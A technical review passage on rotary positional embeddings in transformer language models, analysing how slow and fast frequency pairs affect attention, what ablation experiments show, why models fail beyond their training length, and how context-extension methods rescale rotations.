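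Finally, an experiment could distinguish π, 3.66 and 4.49 by using a model with many closely spaced frequencies between θL = 2 and θL = 6. In current models, these values often fall on the same pair or neighbouring pairs. Researchers should report the dominant pair for each head separately, since an average across heads could again hide which value fits.

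## Do these pairs carry position or content?

Barbero and colleagues see slow pairs as carrying content, because a head that attends to a certain kind of token needs a score that stays about the same wherever the token is. Wu and colleagues, however, count even slow variation with distance as positional information.

The two views are closer than they seem, since Barbero and colleagues don't claim that slow pairs are unaffected by position at every length. They prove that a head with a single rotary pair can't keep nearly all its attention on a chosen token once the text is long enough, because the rotation eventually aligns the query with the wrong keys.

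By Wu and colleagues' own measure, the slowest pairs carry very little positional information. They define a pair's resolution as the smallest distance at which its positional contrast, 1 − cos(θr), reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a pair at Llama 2's band index has a resolution of about 1,000 tokens. The resolution of Llama 3's slowest pair is about 184,000 tokens, over 20 times the model's original training length.

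### Positional and symbolic tasks

In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) define positional and symbolic behaviour by how a head's attention scores change when the tokens before the query are rearranged. A head acts positionally on a text if each position keeps its score whichever token moves there, and symbolically if each token keeps its score wherever it moves. In the formula |q||k|cos(φ − θp), a pair is purely positional if the keys are identical and purely symbolic if θ = 0. They prove that a head can be both at once only if it gives all the earlier tokens the same score.

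They then trained very small models, with one layer, one head and one rotation frequency, on sequences of 33 tokens. In the index task, the last token gives a position and the model must return the symbol there. In the retrieval task, the last token is a symbol and the model must return the number attached to it earlier in the sequence. They tried ten frequencies, from no rotation to exactly one turn over the sequence.

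The index task required the higher frequencies, and retrieval required the lower ones. But even the pairs with the highest frequencies in this experiment complete at most one cycle, so a pair can do a purely positional job without completing a cycle.

The proof that one head can solve the index task uses a pair that makes half a turn. All keys point the same way, and the query's angle encodes the requested position j. The score at position i is then proportional to cos(θ(j − i)), which peaks only at i = j.

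But the peak is very flat. In a 33-token sequence, the cosine one place away from the peak is only 0.0045 lower. For the correct token to get e (about 2.7) times its neighbour's weight, |q||k| would have to be about 220, before any scaling of the scores. If the half turn were spread over 4,096 tokens, |q||k| would have to be about 3.4 million. In a real model, a slow pair can favour one region of a text over another, but it can't pick out a single position.

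The errors on the index task fit this. When the rotation was too slow, accuracy was worst for answers in the middle of the sequence. Retrieval with too fast a rotation was most accurate in the middle.

Another task combined position and content: a symbol appeared at least twice, and the model had to return the number attached to its last occurrence. Models with a single frequency failed, but models with one unrotated pair and one rotating pair succeeded as long as the rotation was not too fast. In Urrutia and colleagues' theoretical solution, the unrotated pair finds the matching symbols and the rotating pair favours the nearer one. The rotating pair turns by less than a full circle divided by the vocabulary size. This is good support for Wu and colleagues' view, because a rotation far too small to identify a position can still decide between two equally good matches.

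Urrutia and colleagues also examined five released models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 families. They gave each model a prompt that listed 256 people with their favourite colours and asked about one person. They then swapped entries in the list and checked whether attention followed an entry to its new position or stayed at the old one. Attention mostly followed the entry in slow pairs and mostly stayed at the old position in moderately fast pairs.

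Part of this result follows from the arithmetic of rotation. If each entry takes about six tokens, the list is about 1,500 tokens long, and the slowest pair in Gemma 2 turns by only 0.16 radians over that length. Such a pair can hardly respond to position, whatever the model has learned. Whole heads also shifted from symbolic towards positional behaviour as the queried entry moved from the start of the list to the end.

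### Removing the largest values

The small models show what slow pairs can do, but not what the large values in released models are for. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tests what these values do by removing them. It calls a coordinate massive if its norm over all tokens is more than five times the average for its head.

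Clusters of massive coordinates appeared in the slow pairs of every RoPE model examined, but not in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT or Jamba, which don't use RoPE. This strengthens the case that RoPE causes the pattern, although the two groups of models differ in other ways too.

While a model read its prompt, Jin and colleagues replaced the largest coordinate of each token's query and key, in every head, with the average value. They stopped once the model began generating its answer, because continuing would have damaged its basic ability to produce language. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, before and after this change on three tasks that depend on information in the prompt and two that test facts the model learned in training.

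| Model | School mathematics | Finding a passkey in 128 tokens | Judging film reviews | Facts about cities | Facts about art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 81.3 → 15.1 | 100 → 2 | 94.7 → 1.8 | 99.7 → 76.4 | 84.0 → 68.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 76.9 → 4.0 | 100 → 9 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 93.5 → 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.6 → 16.1 | 100 → 9 | 96.8 → 6.5 | 97.7 → 81.5 | 96.0 → 69.5 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the large values matter much more for understanding the prompt than for recalling stored facts. The difference is real, but it is less clear-cut than these numbers suggest. Guessing whether a film review is positive or negative would score about 50%, so scores of 2% to 11% suggest that the models mostly failed to give a usable answer. Llama 3's output on this task also became very repetitive. The questions about cities also have two possible answers, so Gemma 2 lost almost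 half of its margin over guessing.

The control, in which Jin and colleagues replaced the smallest values instead of the largest, is also weak. Accuracy hardly changed even when they replaced 20 values per token and head, but replacing a small value with the average makes little difference to the vector. A fairer control would remove the same total magnitude from faster pairs.

A test with false information gives better evidence that the damage is specific to information in the prompt. Jin and colleagues added false statements to the prompt, such as that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. Measured against the real facts, intact Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models scored about 50%. Replacing their largest values raised the scores clearly above 50%, presumably because the models relied on stored knowledge instead of the false statements.

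A comparison of compression methods provides less direct evidence for the same conclusion. AWQ and SmoothQuant, which protect large values, preserved Llama 3's accuracy on all tasks. GPTQ, which doesn't, reduced accuracy on the mathematics tasks to about 75% of its original level but had little effect on factual recall. The methods also differ in other ways, so their treatment of large values may not fully explain these results.

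These results do not directly separate position from content, because replacing a coordinate removes both the constant part of a pair's contribution and the part that varies with distance. The 128-token passkey test gives a clue, since the model failed it almost completely even though a pair at Llama 3's band index turns by only one degree over that length. If the replaced values were mostly in or near the band, that failure had very little to do with distance.

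Jin and colleagues' intervention could have caused the repetitive output by destroying attention sinks across the model, rather than meaning in the ordinary sense. In the Gemma 7B head that looks for apostrophes, pair 118 gives the first token an advantage of 110 over ordinary tokens. Setting the pair's largest query and key coordinates to zero would cut this to about 10. After Gemma's division by 16, this pair would give the first token less than twice the weight of an ordinary token, instead of about a thousand times. Jin and colleagues didn't measure what happened to the sinks.

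### Stopping the rotation

Oka and colleagues ran a more direct test. They stopped the rotation of the slowest pairs in trained models, with no further training. A stopped pair contributes |q||k|cos φ at every distance, so its content remains and only its positional information disappears. (Training a model without slow rotations from the start is a different test, because the model can adapt.)

Perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, was measured on 4,096 tokens of Wikipedia text, and lower is better. The figures in brackets, which are not from the paper, show how many radians the fastest of the stopped pairs would otherwise have turned over the text.

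| Model | Normal | Slowest 10% stopped | Slowest 25% stopped | Slowest 50% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 2.52 | 2.70 (1.0) | 81.66 (4.1) | over 100 (41) |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.54 | 2.58 (1.0) | over 100 (4.1) | over 100 (41) |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.29 | 2.29 (0.03) | 2.29 (0.22) | 84.50 (5.8) |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.22 | 6.22 (0.015) | 6.22 (0.13) | 7.46 (4.1) |
| Phi-3-small | 2.84 | 46.11 (0.015) | 46.36 (0.13) | over 100 (4.1) |

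Oka and colleagues conclude that pairs slower than the high-norm band act much like unrotated dimensions. The rotation angles suggest a simpler explanation for most of the table. Stopping a quarter of the pairs removes up to 4.1 radians of rotation in Llama 2 but at most 0.22 in Llama 3, so Llama 3's result is what one would expect if those pairs had barely rotated.

The Qwen3 result helps separate the two explanations. Stopping the rotation of pairs 48 to 63 also stops the pairs around the model's band, which is at index 51, yet perplexity stays at 6.22. It should have risen if only the pairs slower than the band were dispensable. At this text length, pair 51 turns by only 0.07 radians.

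The effect of removing rotation depends on the model as well as the angle. Removing up to 4.1 radians of rotation raises Qwen3's perplexity by a fifth but ruins Llama 2. This may be because Qwen3's longest vectors are in pairs that turn by much less than 4.1 radians, while Llama 2's band turns by nearly 2 radians.

Llama 3.1, which slows these pairs to handle longer texts, fits the angle explanation. With half the pairs stopped, its perplexity rose only to 5.53, compared with 84.50 for Llama 3. Its scaling rule reduces the angle that the fastest of the stopped pairs would normally turn from about 5.8 radians to 2.1. A version of Llama 2 extended with YaRN, which also slows these pairs, doesn't fit the explanation. Stopping 10% of its pairs raised perplexity from 2.81 to 5.08, a much larger increase than in the original Llama 2. But YaRN also rescales the attention scores. If the stopped pairs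 lost that scaling, their contributions would shrink as well as stop rotating.

These tests don't show what the slowest pairs do in a full window. Qwen3's configured length is 40,960 tokens, ten times the length of the test, and its slowest quarter of pairs would turn by up to 1.3 radians over that distance. Llama 3's would turn by up to 0.44 radians over 8,192 tokens. The tests also use perplexity, which is an average over all tokens, most of which a model can predict from nearby text, so it could stay the same even if the model got worse at the few predictions that depend on distant tokens.

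Oka and colleagues' tests on small models partly fill the gap, because some used the full training length. The results below are for models trained and tested on 1,024-token texts, again with the largest removed angle in brackets.

| Base | Normal | Slowest 10% stopped | Slowest 25% stopped | Slowest 50% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 20.07 | 20.19 (1.9) | 22.37 (5.7) | 32.39 (32) |
| 10,000 | 19.53 | 19.53 (0.24) | 19.53 (1.0) | 21.41 (10) |
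| 500,000 | 19.55 | 19.55 (0.007) | 19.55 (0.05) | 19.55 (1.4) |
| 1,000,000 | 19.59 | 19.59 (0.004) | 19.59 (0.03) | 19.59 (1.0) |

Perplexity doesn't change until the largest removed angle exceeds 1.4 radians, a little less than a quarter turn. In the first row, the model's band index is about 60, which is inside the slowest 10%, so the band's rotation was stopped. Perplexity rose by only 0.6%, although the band would have turned by about 1.5 radians. This favours Barbero and colleagues' view, since the model seems to depend on the band's vectors much more than on their rotation. But large models are more sensitive. Gemma's perplexity rose by 7% when Oka and colleagues removed at most 1 radian of rotation.

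### Why does Phi-3 collapse?

Phi-3-small is an exception. Stopping the rotation of its slowest 10% of pairs raises perplexity from 2.84 to 46.11, even though each turns less than 0.02 radians (about one degree) over the whole text. Qwen3 has the same base and number of pairs, so the test removed exactly the same angles from it, but this had no effect.

Oka and colleagues attribute the collapse to Phi-3's block-sparse attention, in which each head can attend only to certain blocks of the text. They argue that this leaves fewer routes for long-range positional information, so Phi-3 depends more on the slow pairs. They add that in Llama and Gemma, several query heads share the same keys and values, so other heads can make up for the loss. They did not test either claim.

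The second claim doesn't match the published configurations. In Llama-2-7B and Gemma 7B, each query head has its own keys and values, while in Phi-3-small, four query heads share each key. By this argument, Phi-3 should have been better protected than Llama 2.

Sparse attention could make Phi-3 more dependent on its slow pairs, but it doesn't explain how one degree of rotation could matter so much. With vectors as long as those in Gemma's pair 118, that rotation would change one pair's contribution to the query-key dot product by less than 3, or less than 0.3 after dividing by the square root of the head dimension. For the effect to be large, Phi-3 would need much longer vectors, or small changes that add up across many pairs and layers.

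The damage also hardly grows when more pairs stop rotating. Stopping 25% of pairs instead of 10% removes angles up to nine times as large, yet perplexity rises only from 46.11 to 46.36. In the long-context version of Phi-3, perplexity is 62.20 at 10% and 62.18 at 25%. If the loss of rotation caused the damage, one would expect removing larger angles to do more harm.

This pattern could come from an unintended change in how the modified code handles Phi-3, or from Phi-3 depending unusually heavily on one of the very slowest pairs. Running the modified code with every pair still rotating would test the first possibility, and stopping one pair at a time would test the second. Until someone runs these tests, the Phi-3 result is weak evidence that very slow rotations carry important positional information.

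### How much depends on the fraction of a turn?

Depending on the angle, a pair's contribution ranges from −|q||k| to +|q||k|. If a pair turns by an angle x of up to half a circle, distance alone can change its contribution by at most sin(x/2) of that range. This limit is 3% for a hundredth of a turn, 31% for a tenth, 71% for a quarter and 100% for a half.

Llama 3's slowest pairs are near the bottom of this scale even over its full training length, so calling them content channels is reasonable. The high-norm bands of released models make between a tenth and half of a turn, so distance could account for a third to nearly all of the range in those bands.

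How much the contribution changes with distance depends on the starting angle φ. In Gemma's pair 118, distance could change the contribution by 75% of its range over the 8,192-token window, but for an ordinary key the change is only about 20%. This smaller change is still enough to cause the large drop in attention weight for ordinary tokens in the middle of the window.

Over the first 500 tokens, the same pair's contribution for an ordinary key changes by only 11, which changes the token's weight by a factor of two. Slow pairs will therefore tend to look like content channels in experiments on short prompts, even when they have a considerable positional effect over a full window.

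## What goes wrong with these pairs beyond the trained length?

Models with rotary embeddings often fail abruptly once a text is longer than the training length L. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* gives the example of a model with one billion parameters, a base of 500,000 and a training length of 4,096 tokens. On RULER, a set of artificial retrieval and counting tasks, the model scored 39.7% at its training length and 0.01% at twice that length.

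The partial-cycle pairs are an obvious possible cause of failures beyond L, because they are the only pairs that reach new angles there. But a longer text also gives the fast pairs more chances to disturb the attention scores, and softmax has to divide attention among more tokens. Both problems begin well before L, so they could explain a gradual decline better than a sudden collapse.

### Angles outside the trained range

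Beyond the trained length L, a full-cycle pair only repeats angles seen in training, although in new combinations with the other pairs. A partial-cycle pair reaches angles that did not occur in training, and the model has not learned to keep the pair's contribution in a reasonable range at those angles.

In the Phi-1 head that Jonasson examined, pair 12 keeps the scores of ordinary tokens low throughout the 2,048-token window. The pair turns by 0.001 radians per token, its starting angle is about 4.17 radians, and |q||k| is about 67. The table extends the cosine formula past the window. Its last column shows the attention a token would get relative to one right next to the query, if all the other pairs contributed equally to both.

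| Distance | Contribution of pair 12 | Relative attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −34.8 | 1 |
| 1,024 | −67.0 | 0.02 |
| 2,048 | −34.8 | 1 |
| 2,300 | −19.5 | 7 |
| 2,600 | 0.3 | 81 |
| 3,000 | 26.4 | 2,100 |
| 4,096 | 66.8 | 330,000 |

These are calculations for one pair, not measurements of Phi-1 on long texts, but the other pairs would have to change a great deal to offset a factor of 330,000. This head normally attends to the current token and the two before it, whereas in a text twice the training length, pair 12 would push it towards tokens about 4,000 places back.

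The damage depends on the lengths of the query and key vectors as well as the rotation angle. If |q||k| were 1 instead of 67, the same rotation would raise the weight of a token 4,096 places back by only 21%.

It also depends on how far the pair turns in training. Suppose a pair makes t turns within L, where t is at most one half, and its starting angle is exactly at Jonasson's bound. Its contribution then changes from negative to positive at a distance of

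L × (1/2 + 1/(4t))

This is 1.27 times the training length for Phi-1's pair 12, about 1.4 and 1.9 times at the band indices of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and nearly 80 times for Llama 3's slowest pair. The slowest pairs are therefore the safest just past L. The danger comes from pairs that have long vectors and also rotate through a sizeable part of a turn in training. The high-norm bands of released models usually lie among these pairs.

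### The attention sink loses its advantage

*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* measured a related change in Llama 3 8B. Within the 8,192-token window, the share of attention on the first token varied between heads but was stable overall. It fell sharply past the window and approached zero at much longer lengths. When the researchers left out the rotations, the share stayed about the same at all lengths.

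Within the context window, the first token gets the highest attention score because its short key has a dot product near zero with the query, while most other keys have negative ones. But rotation gradually spreads the query and key clusters around the origin. Once the clusters overlap, some ordinary keys have large positive dot products with the query and score higher than the first token. The largest query-key dot product rose with text length only when the rotations were on.

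This is the same failure as in the Phi-1 calculation, described in terms of the sink. The attention the first token loses goes to other tokens, most of them irrelevant. The measurements cover whole query and key vectors, so they don't show which pairs are responsible. But in the full-cycle pairs, the keys are already spread around the circle by the end of the window, so most of the extra spreading after L should come from partial-cycle pairs.

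### Two ways to extend Llama 2

Liu and colleagues tested the unseen-angle explanation by fine-tuning Llama 2 with different bases on texts of the original length, 4,096 tokens. The standard base of 10,000 performed worst on longer texts, while larger and smaller bases both helped, for opposite reasons.

A larger base slows the rotations, so a longer text produces only angles that pretraining already covered. This works until pair 46, the fastest partial-cycle pair, runs out of familiar angles. Liu and colleagues take the limit to be this pair's period under the new base β:

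T = 2π·β^(92/128)

Llama 2's critical dimension is 92. With a base of 1,000,000, the predicted limit is about 129,000 tokens. Pair 46 made only 87% of a turn in pretraining, so it reaches angles outside its pretraining range a little earlier, at about 112,000 tokens. In models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, perplexity stayed steady until close to the predicted limit and then rose steeply.

A smaller base speeds up the rotations, so the slow pairs cover more of the circle during fine-tuning. Lowering the base from 10,000 to 8,000 hardly helped, lowering it to 2,608 helped moderately, and the gains grew as the base fell further to 652. Within 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair covers roughly a quarter of the circle at a base of 2,608, half at 1,304 and all of it at 652. With a base of 500, perplexity rose gently with length and had no clear breaking point.

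Liu and colleagues then compared bases of 1,000,000 and 500 in models fine-tuned on 16,000-token texts. The second column below, which is not in their paper, shows how many of Llama 2's 18 partial-cycle pairs would have rotated past the angles they covered in pretraining. With a base of 500, every pair completes at least one full turn during fine-tuning, so longer texts produce no new angles in any single pair.

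| Text length | Pairs outside their range, base 1,000,000 | Perplexity, base 1,000,000 | Perplexity, base 500 | Perplexity, base 500, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 2 or 3 | 7.07 | 9.49 | 9.13 |
| 256,000 | 12 | 76.82 | 12.41 | 10.01 |
| 512,000 | 18 | 1,755.87 | 23.99 | 12.07 |
| 1 million | 18 | 4,914.81 | 51.28 | 19.07 |

With the large base, perplexity is good while only two or three pairs are out of range and very poor once most of them are. ("Scaled" means that the attention scores also grow with the logarithm of the text length, which counteracts the spreading of softmax over more tokens.)

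Changing the base alters nearly every pair, so these results alone don't prove that the slow ones cause the failure. Liu and colleagues ran two further experiments on Llama 2 7B that changed only the 18 partial-cycle pairs. In the first, they capped positions at 4,096 for these pairs and let the others rotate normally. The attention scores became much steadier, apart from an outlier in one head, and the model performed better on long texts. In the second, they deleted the pairs and fine-tuned the model, which then handled texts of more than 20,000 tokens and did much better than a model fine-tuned in the same way with the pairs intact. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that perplexity rises suddenly because the slow pairs reach angles the model did not see in training.

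### Low perplexity without retrieval

Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a model can use distant text. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* repeated the small-base experiment, fine-tuning Llama 2 on 32,000-token texts with a base of 500. Perplexity was low even at 128,000 tokens, but the model could not retrieve information from texts as short as 1,000 tokens. The paper calls this a superficial long-context capability.

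The paper's explanation rests on the average advantage of a near-copy of the query over a random key. If all coordinates have equal variance, this advantage is proportional to B(p), the sum of cos(pθ_i) over all pairs. Under the paper's criterion, B(p) must stay at or above zero for every distance p up to the intended length. The smallest base that achieves this has no simple formula, but numerical calculation gives 27,000 for 4,000 tokens, 84,000 for 8,000, 640,000 for 32,000, 7.8 million for 128,000 and about 510 million for one million.

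The bound depends on whether the slow pairs add enough to B(p) to outweigh the fast pairs. At a distance of 2,000 tokens, Llama 2's 18 partial-cycle pairs add 7.9. The other 46 cosines partly cancel, and if their angles are treated as random, their sum typically lies within about 5 of zero. At some distances that sum will be low enough to make the total negative. With Llama 3's base, the 29 partial-cycle pairs add 25.9 at the same distance, which the fast pairs can hardly ever cancel. With a base of 500, even the slowest pair has turned by 4.4 radians, so no group of pairs makes a consistently positive contribution. Lowering the base enough to remove unseen angles therefore also removes the part of the score that distinguishes matching content at a distance.

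The experiments mostly support this account. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on 32,000-token texts with various bases, perplexity hardly differed between them, but retrieval accuracy dropped clearly for bases below the predicted minimum. A base of 200,000 gave the best perplexity but very poor retrieval. The short fine-tuning, only 1,000 steps, probably doesn't explain the poor retrieval, because a 2-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on a trillion tokens, with a base of 100 and 4,096-token texts, could retrieve information only from about the last 500 tokens.

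Another test compared two ways of extending Llama 2 to 32,000 tokens without producing angles unseen in training. One raised the base to 5 million. The other slowed the slowest 20 pairs by a factor of eight and the faster ones by less, which made B(p) negative at 2,554 distances up to 30,000. At that length, retrieval accuracy was 27% with the larger base and zero with the other method, so avoiding unseen angles is evidently not enough to preserve retrieval.

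The bound is approximate, because trained models don't have equal variance in all pairs. Long vectors in slow pairs should make matching content easier to recognise than B(p) suggests. Llama 2's base of 10,000 is below the 27,000 that the bound requires for its 4,096-token window, yet the model doesn't collapse within that window. So B(p) is better read as a measure of how hard retrieval becomes than as the point where a model stops working.

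### Proofs about very long texts

Barbero and colleagues prove a more basic limit in their Theorem 6.1. A head with a single rotary pair can't keep nearly all its attention on a chosen token if the text is long enough. The proof uses the fact that a rotation whose angle never exactly repeats eventually comes arbitrarily close to every angle.

Barbero and colleagues chose the single-pair case for simplicity, but they note that high-norm bands are often concentrated on one frequency. The theorem supports their view that slow pairs can't carry content reliably at every length. It doesn't give the length at which they become unreliable, which matters in practice because Llama 3's slowest pair takes about 1.3 million tokens to make even half a turn. A head with many pairs could also use some of them to correct errors in others. As Barbero and colleagues point out, the theorem helps explain why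 developers raise the base for longer texts, but it explains little about failures at 1.5 or 2 times the training length.

*RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) considers heads with many pairs. It proves that, as the text gets longer, a head loses its preference for nearby tokens. The head also loses its consistency between tokens, so a key that scores higher than another at one position may score lower at a different one. In both cases, the probability of getting the order wrong approaches one half, the same as guessing. The paper also shows that a score can stay the same when a key moves to another position or when a different token replaces it.

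The theory implies that a larger base makes it easier to tell different tokens apart but harder to tell positions apart. In experiments by Du and colleagues, using many heads and layers did not overcome these limits. They suggest that future models may need a new way to represent order.

How soon this happens depends on assumptions about the vectors. According to Wu, Du and Peng, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, its Gaussian approximation assumes that no frequency dominates the score. In many trained heads, a slow pair does dominate, and if that pair has hardly turned, the order of the head's scores can remain stable at lengths where the approximation predicts a nearly random order. A larger base also causes only a partial loss of position information, because it reduces the number of other fast pairs but pair 0 still turns by one radian per token.

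*Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) adds two more limits on the base. It argues that misalignment builds up from layer to layer, so deeper models need a larger base, and that limited numerical precision sets an upper bound, which becomes a hard barrier past one million tokens. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* predicts that depth has the opposite effect, because stacked layers can pass information across distances that no single layer can handle. That seems more plausible, since the rotations themselves don't accumulate across layers. Each layer computes new queries and keys, and RoPE doesn't rotate the values that pass information on.

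### Reversals caused by fast pairs

Wu, Du and Peng study reversals without assuming that all pairs have similar magnitudes. They fix the vectors of a query and two keys and vary only the distance. A reversal occurs at any distance where the key that scores higher at distance zero scores lower.

The fast pairs' contribution to the difference between the two scores behaves much like random noise around zero. Its standard deviation is U/√2, where U² is the sum of the squared amplitudes of the fast pairs in that difference. If the slow pairs contribute a nearly constant lead μ, then the share of distances with a reversal is about

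Φ(−μ√2/U)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With μ = 5 and U = 5, the order reverses at about 8% of distances. With U = 10, it does so at 24%. A longer text makes matters worse because more pairs turn far enough to behave like noise, and fewer are left to provide the steady lead.

Fast pairs also let a head distinguish neighbouring positions, so weakening them makes this harder. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, there is a text length beyond which a given comparison between keys can't avoid both reversals and insensitivity to single-token shifts at once.

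They tested the idea on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without further training. In 5% or 10% of the heads, they either multiplied the fast pairs' contribution to the score by a factor between 0 and 2.5 or stopped those pairs from rotating. A pair counted as fast if it made at least a little over 0.8 of a turn within the prompt, so the fast pairs were nearly the same pairs as those that complete a cycle.

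At least one change improved accuracy in 31 of 49 task settings for Qwen3 and 32 of 49 for Llama. Qwen3 gained most on counting objects in 16,000-token texts, where removing the fast contributions raised accuracy from 4% to 24%. Llama gained most on finding the item next to a given one in a list, where making the fast contributions 1.75 times as large raised accuracy from 0% to 25%.

These gains amount to five more correct answers out of 25 and three more out of 12. Wu and colleagues picked the best of three to seven changes using the same few questions on which they report the gains, so some improvement would be likely by chance. They say the choices still need testing on new examples.

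The losses are more convincing. Doubling the fast pairs' contribution in 5% of Llama's heads cut accuracy on a basic question-answering task from 97.5% to 45%, and multiplying the contribution by 2.5 cut accuracy to zero. Qwen3 was much less sensitive on its tasks. Fast pairs can therefore ruin a model's answers without any unfamiliar angles, although raising their contribution also changes the overall size of the scores. The prompt lengths that Wu and colleagues state are at most 16,000 tokens, well within what both models can handle, so their results are evidence about the decline inside the window, not the collapse beyond it.

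### Softmax over more tokens

Longer texts would make attention harder even with no rotation at all. Suppose one relevant token has a score s higher than each of N other tokens, which all tie. Its weight is

exp(s) / (exp(s) + N)

With a lead of 8, the relevant token gets 42% of the attention among 4,096 other tokens, 27% among 8,192, 8% among 32,768 and 2% among 131,072. This dilution is serious in very long contexts but builds up slowly. Doubling the number of other tokens at most halves the relevant token's weight, and an extra lead of 0.7 offsets that. In the Phi-1 calculation, by contrast, going from one to two training lengths shifts the score of the most distant tokens by nearly 13 after scaling.

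In Liu and colleagues' models with a base of 500, the slow pairs reach no angles they didn't see in training, so the results give an idea of the effect in practice. Scaling the attention scores with text length hardly changed perplexity at 128,000 tokens but lowered it from 51 to 19 at one million.

### How much of the failure do unseen angles explain?

*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* provides the best comparison for separating the causes. It trains several versions of the same small models on 4,096-token texts. Two versions rotate only half of each head's coordinates. One keeps the usual slow frequencies, while the other uses only frequencies that complete at least two turns within the training length. The table gives RULER accuracy in per cent at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

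| Version | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All coordinates rotate, base 500,000 | 39.7 → 0.01 → 0.03 | 46.2 → 0.14 → 0.01 |
| Half rotate, base 500,000 | 43.1 → 0.14 → 0 | 51.3 → 0.4 → 0.03 |
| Half rotate, no slow frequencies | 39.2 → 29.7 → 14.3 | 44.9 → 37.5 → 22.0 |
| Half rotate, no slow frequencies, scaled scores | 39.2 → 35.6 → 30.8 | 44.9 → 43.4 → 42.0 |
| All rotate, base 652 | 16.0 → 7.6 → 2.4 | 28.0 → 14.3 → 5.1 |

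When half of the coordinates rotate, models with the slow frequencies lose almost all their accuracy at twice the training length. Without those frequencies, the smaller model keeps about three quarters of its accuracy and the larger one more than four fifths. Unseen slow angles therefore seem to cause most of the collapse just past the training length. Dilution and fast-pair reversals can't be the main cause, because both are still present in the models without slow frequencies.

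Dilution matters more as the text gets longer. At 16,000 tokens, scaling the attention scores roughly doubles the accuracy of the versions without slow frequencies. Even with scaling, the smaller model loses about a fifth of its original accuracy and the larger one about 6%. Reversals and other causes may explain these remaining losses.

The models with a base of 652 also have almost no angles in their slow pairs that were unseen in training, but their accuracy starts low and falls by at least half each time the length doubles. This agrees with the argument that a head needs some stable coordinates to recognise content at a distance. Half-rotated heads have them because half of their coordinates don't rotate.

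The exact proportions are uncertain. The models are small and were trained on only 21 billion tokens. The version without slow frequencies also slowed the fastest pair to one turn every 32 tokens, so it differs from the ordinary half-rotated version at both ends of the frequency range. The size of the collapse also depends on the task. On LongBench, which uses more realistic tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions about them, the smaller ordinary model's score fell from 14.6 to 8.2 at twice the training length, instead of to nearly zero.

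Inside the training window, no slow angle is completely new, so a decline there must have other causes. Reversals, dilution and the shortage of long-distance examples that An and colleagues measured could all contribute. The slow pairs may still contribute too, because that shortage means a model gets very little training on the last part of each slow pair's range. None of these experiments separates the effect of that limited training from the effects of dilution and the fast pairs.

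## How do context-extension methods change these pairs?

Developers usually train a model on texts of moderate length, then extend it to longer ones by slowing its rotations, often with some further training. After slowing, a partial-cycle pair needs a longer text to reach angles that did not occur in training. The methods differ mainly in how much they slow each pair.

Llama 2's pair 53 is a good example because the model's band index is 53.5. The pair rotates by 0.000487 radians per token, or 2.0 radians over the 4,096-token training window and 8.0 radians over 16,384 tokens. The table shows how each method changes this pair when extending the window to 16,384 tokens. The last column gives the number of pairs that don't complete a turn in the longer window.

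| Method | Slowing of pair 0 | Slowing of pair 53 | Largest angle of pair 53 (radians) | Partial-cycle pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | none | none | 8.0 | 9 |
| Position interpolation | 4 times | 4 times | 2.0 | 18 |
| NTK-aware scaling | none | 3.2 times | 2.5 | 16 |
| YaRN | none | 4 times | 2.0 | 18 |
| Base raised to 500,000 | none | 25.5 times | 0.3 | 25 |

### Position interpolation

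Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, replace each position m with mL/L′, where L′ is the new length. This is the same as dividing every rotation frequency by s = L′/L, which is 4 in the example. A token at position 16,000 gets the angles that position 4,000 had in training, so no pair goes beyond its trained range.

"Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation" proves that the attention score at an in-between position, such as 1,000.25, lies close to a straight line between the scores at the whole-number positions on either side. The bound on this error is about 600 times smaller than the bound on scores beyond the trained length. This ratio makes the difference sound more impressive than it is, because the first bound limits an error and the second limits the whole score.

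The slow pairs are easy to slow further because the error grows with the square of the rotation frequency, so it comes almost entirely from the fast pairs. If all pairs had equally long vectors, Llama 2's 18 partial-cycle pairs would contribute about two millionths of the error.

Chen and colleagues tested interpolation on the first LLaMA models, which have a 2,048-token window. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on books rose from 7.20 at 2,048 tokens to over 1,000 at 4,096. With interpolation to 8,192 tokens, perplexity at that length was below 20 without further training and 6.95 after 1,000 training steps. Training on long texts without slowing the rotations extended the usable window only to 2,560 tokens after more than 10,000 steps.

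Position interpolation also slows the fast pairs. Pair 0 now turns by a quarter of a radian per token instead of a full radian, so neighbouring tokens are harder to tell apart.

Chen and colleagues also suggest penalising large query-key products during training, which might limit the damage from unseen angles without slowing the rotation. They knew of no language model trained this way.

### NTK-aware scaling

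A developer known as bloc97 proposed a way to spare the fast pairs in a 2023 Reddit post. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, give the formula, which raises the base from b to

b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2))

The exponent slows the slowest pair by a factor of exactly s and leaves the speed of pair 0 unchanged. Each pair i in between slows by a factor of s^(2i/(d−2)), as *CoPE* also states. In the example, the base rises from 10,000 to about 40,900, and pair 53 slows by a factor of 4^(106/126) ≈ 3.2.

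Every partial-cycle pair except the slowest therefore slows by a smaller factor than the window grows. Pair 53 leaves its trained range at about 13,100 tokens, and pair 46 at about 11,300.

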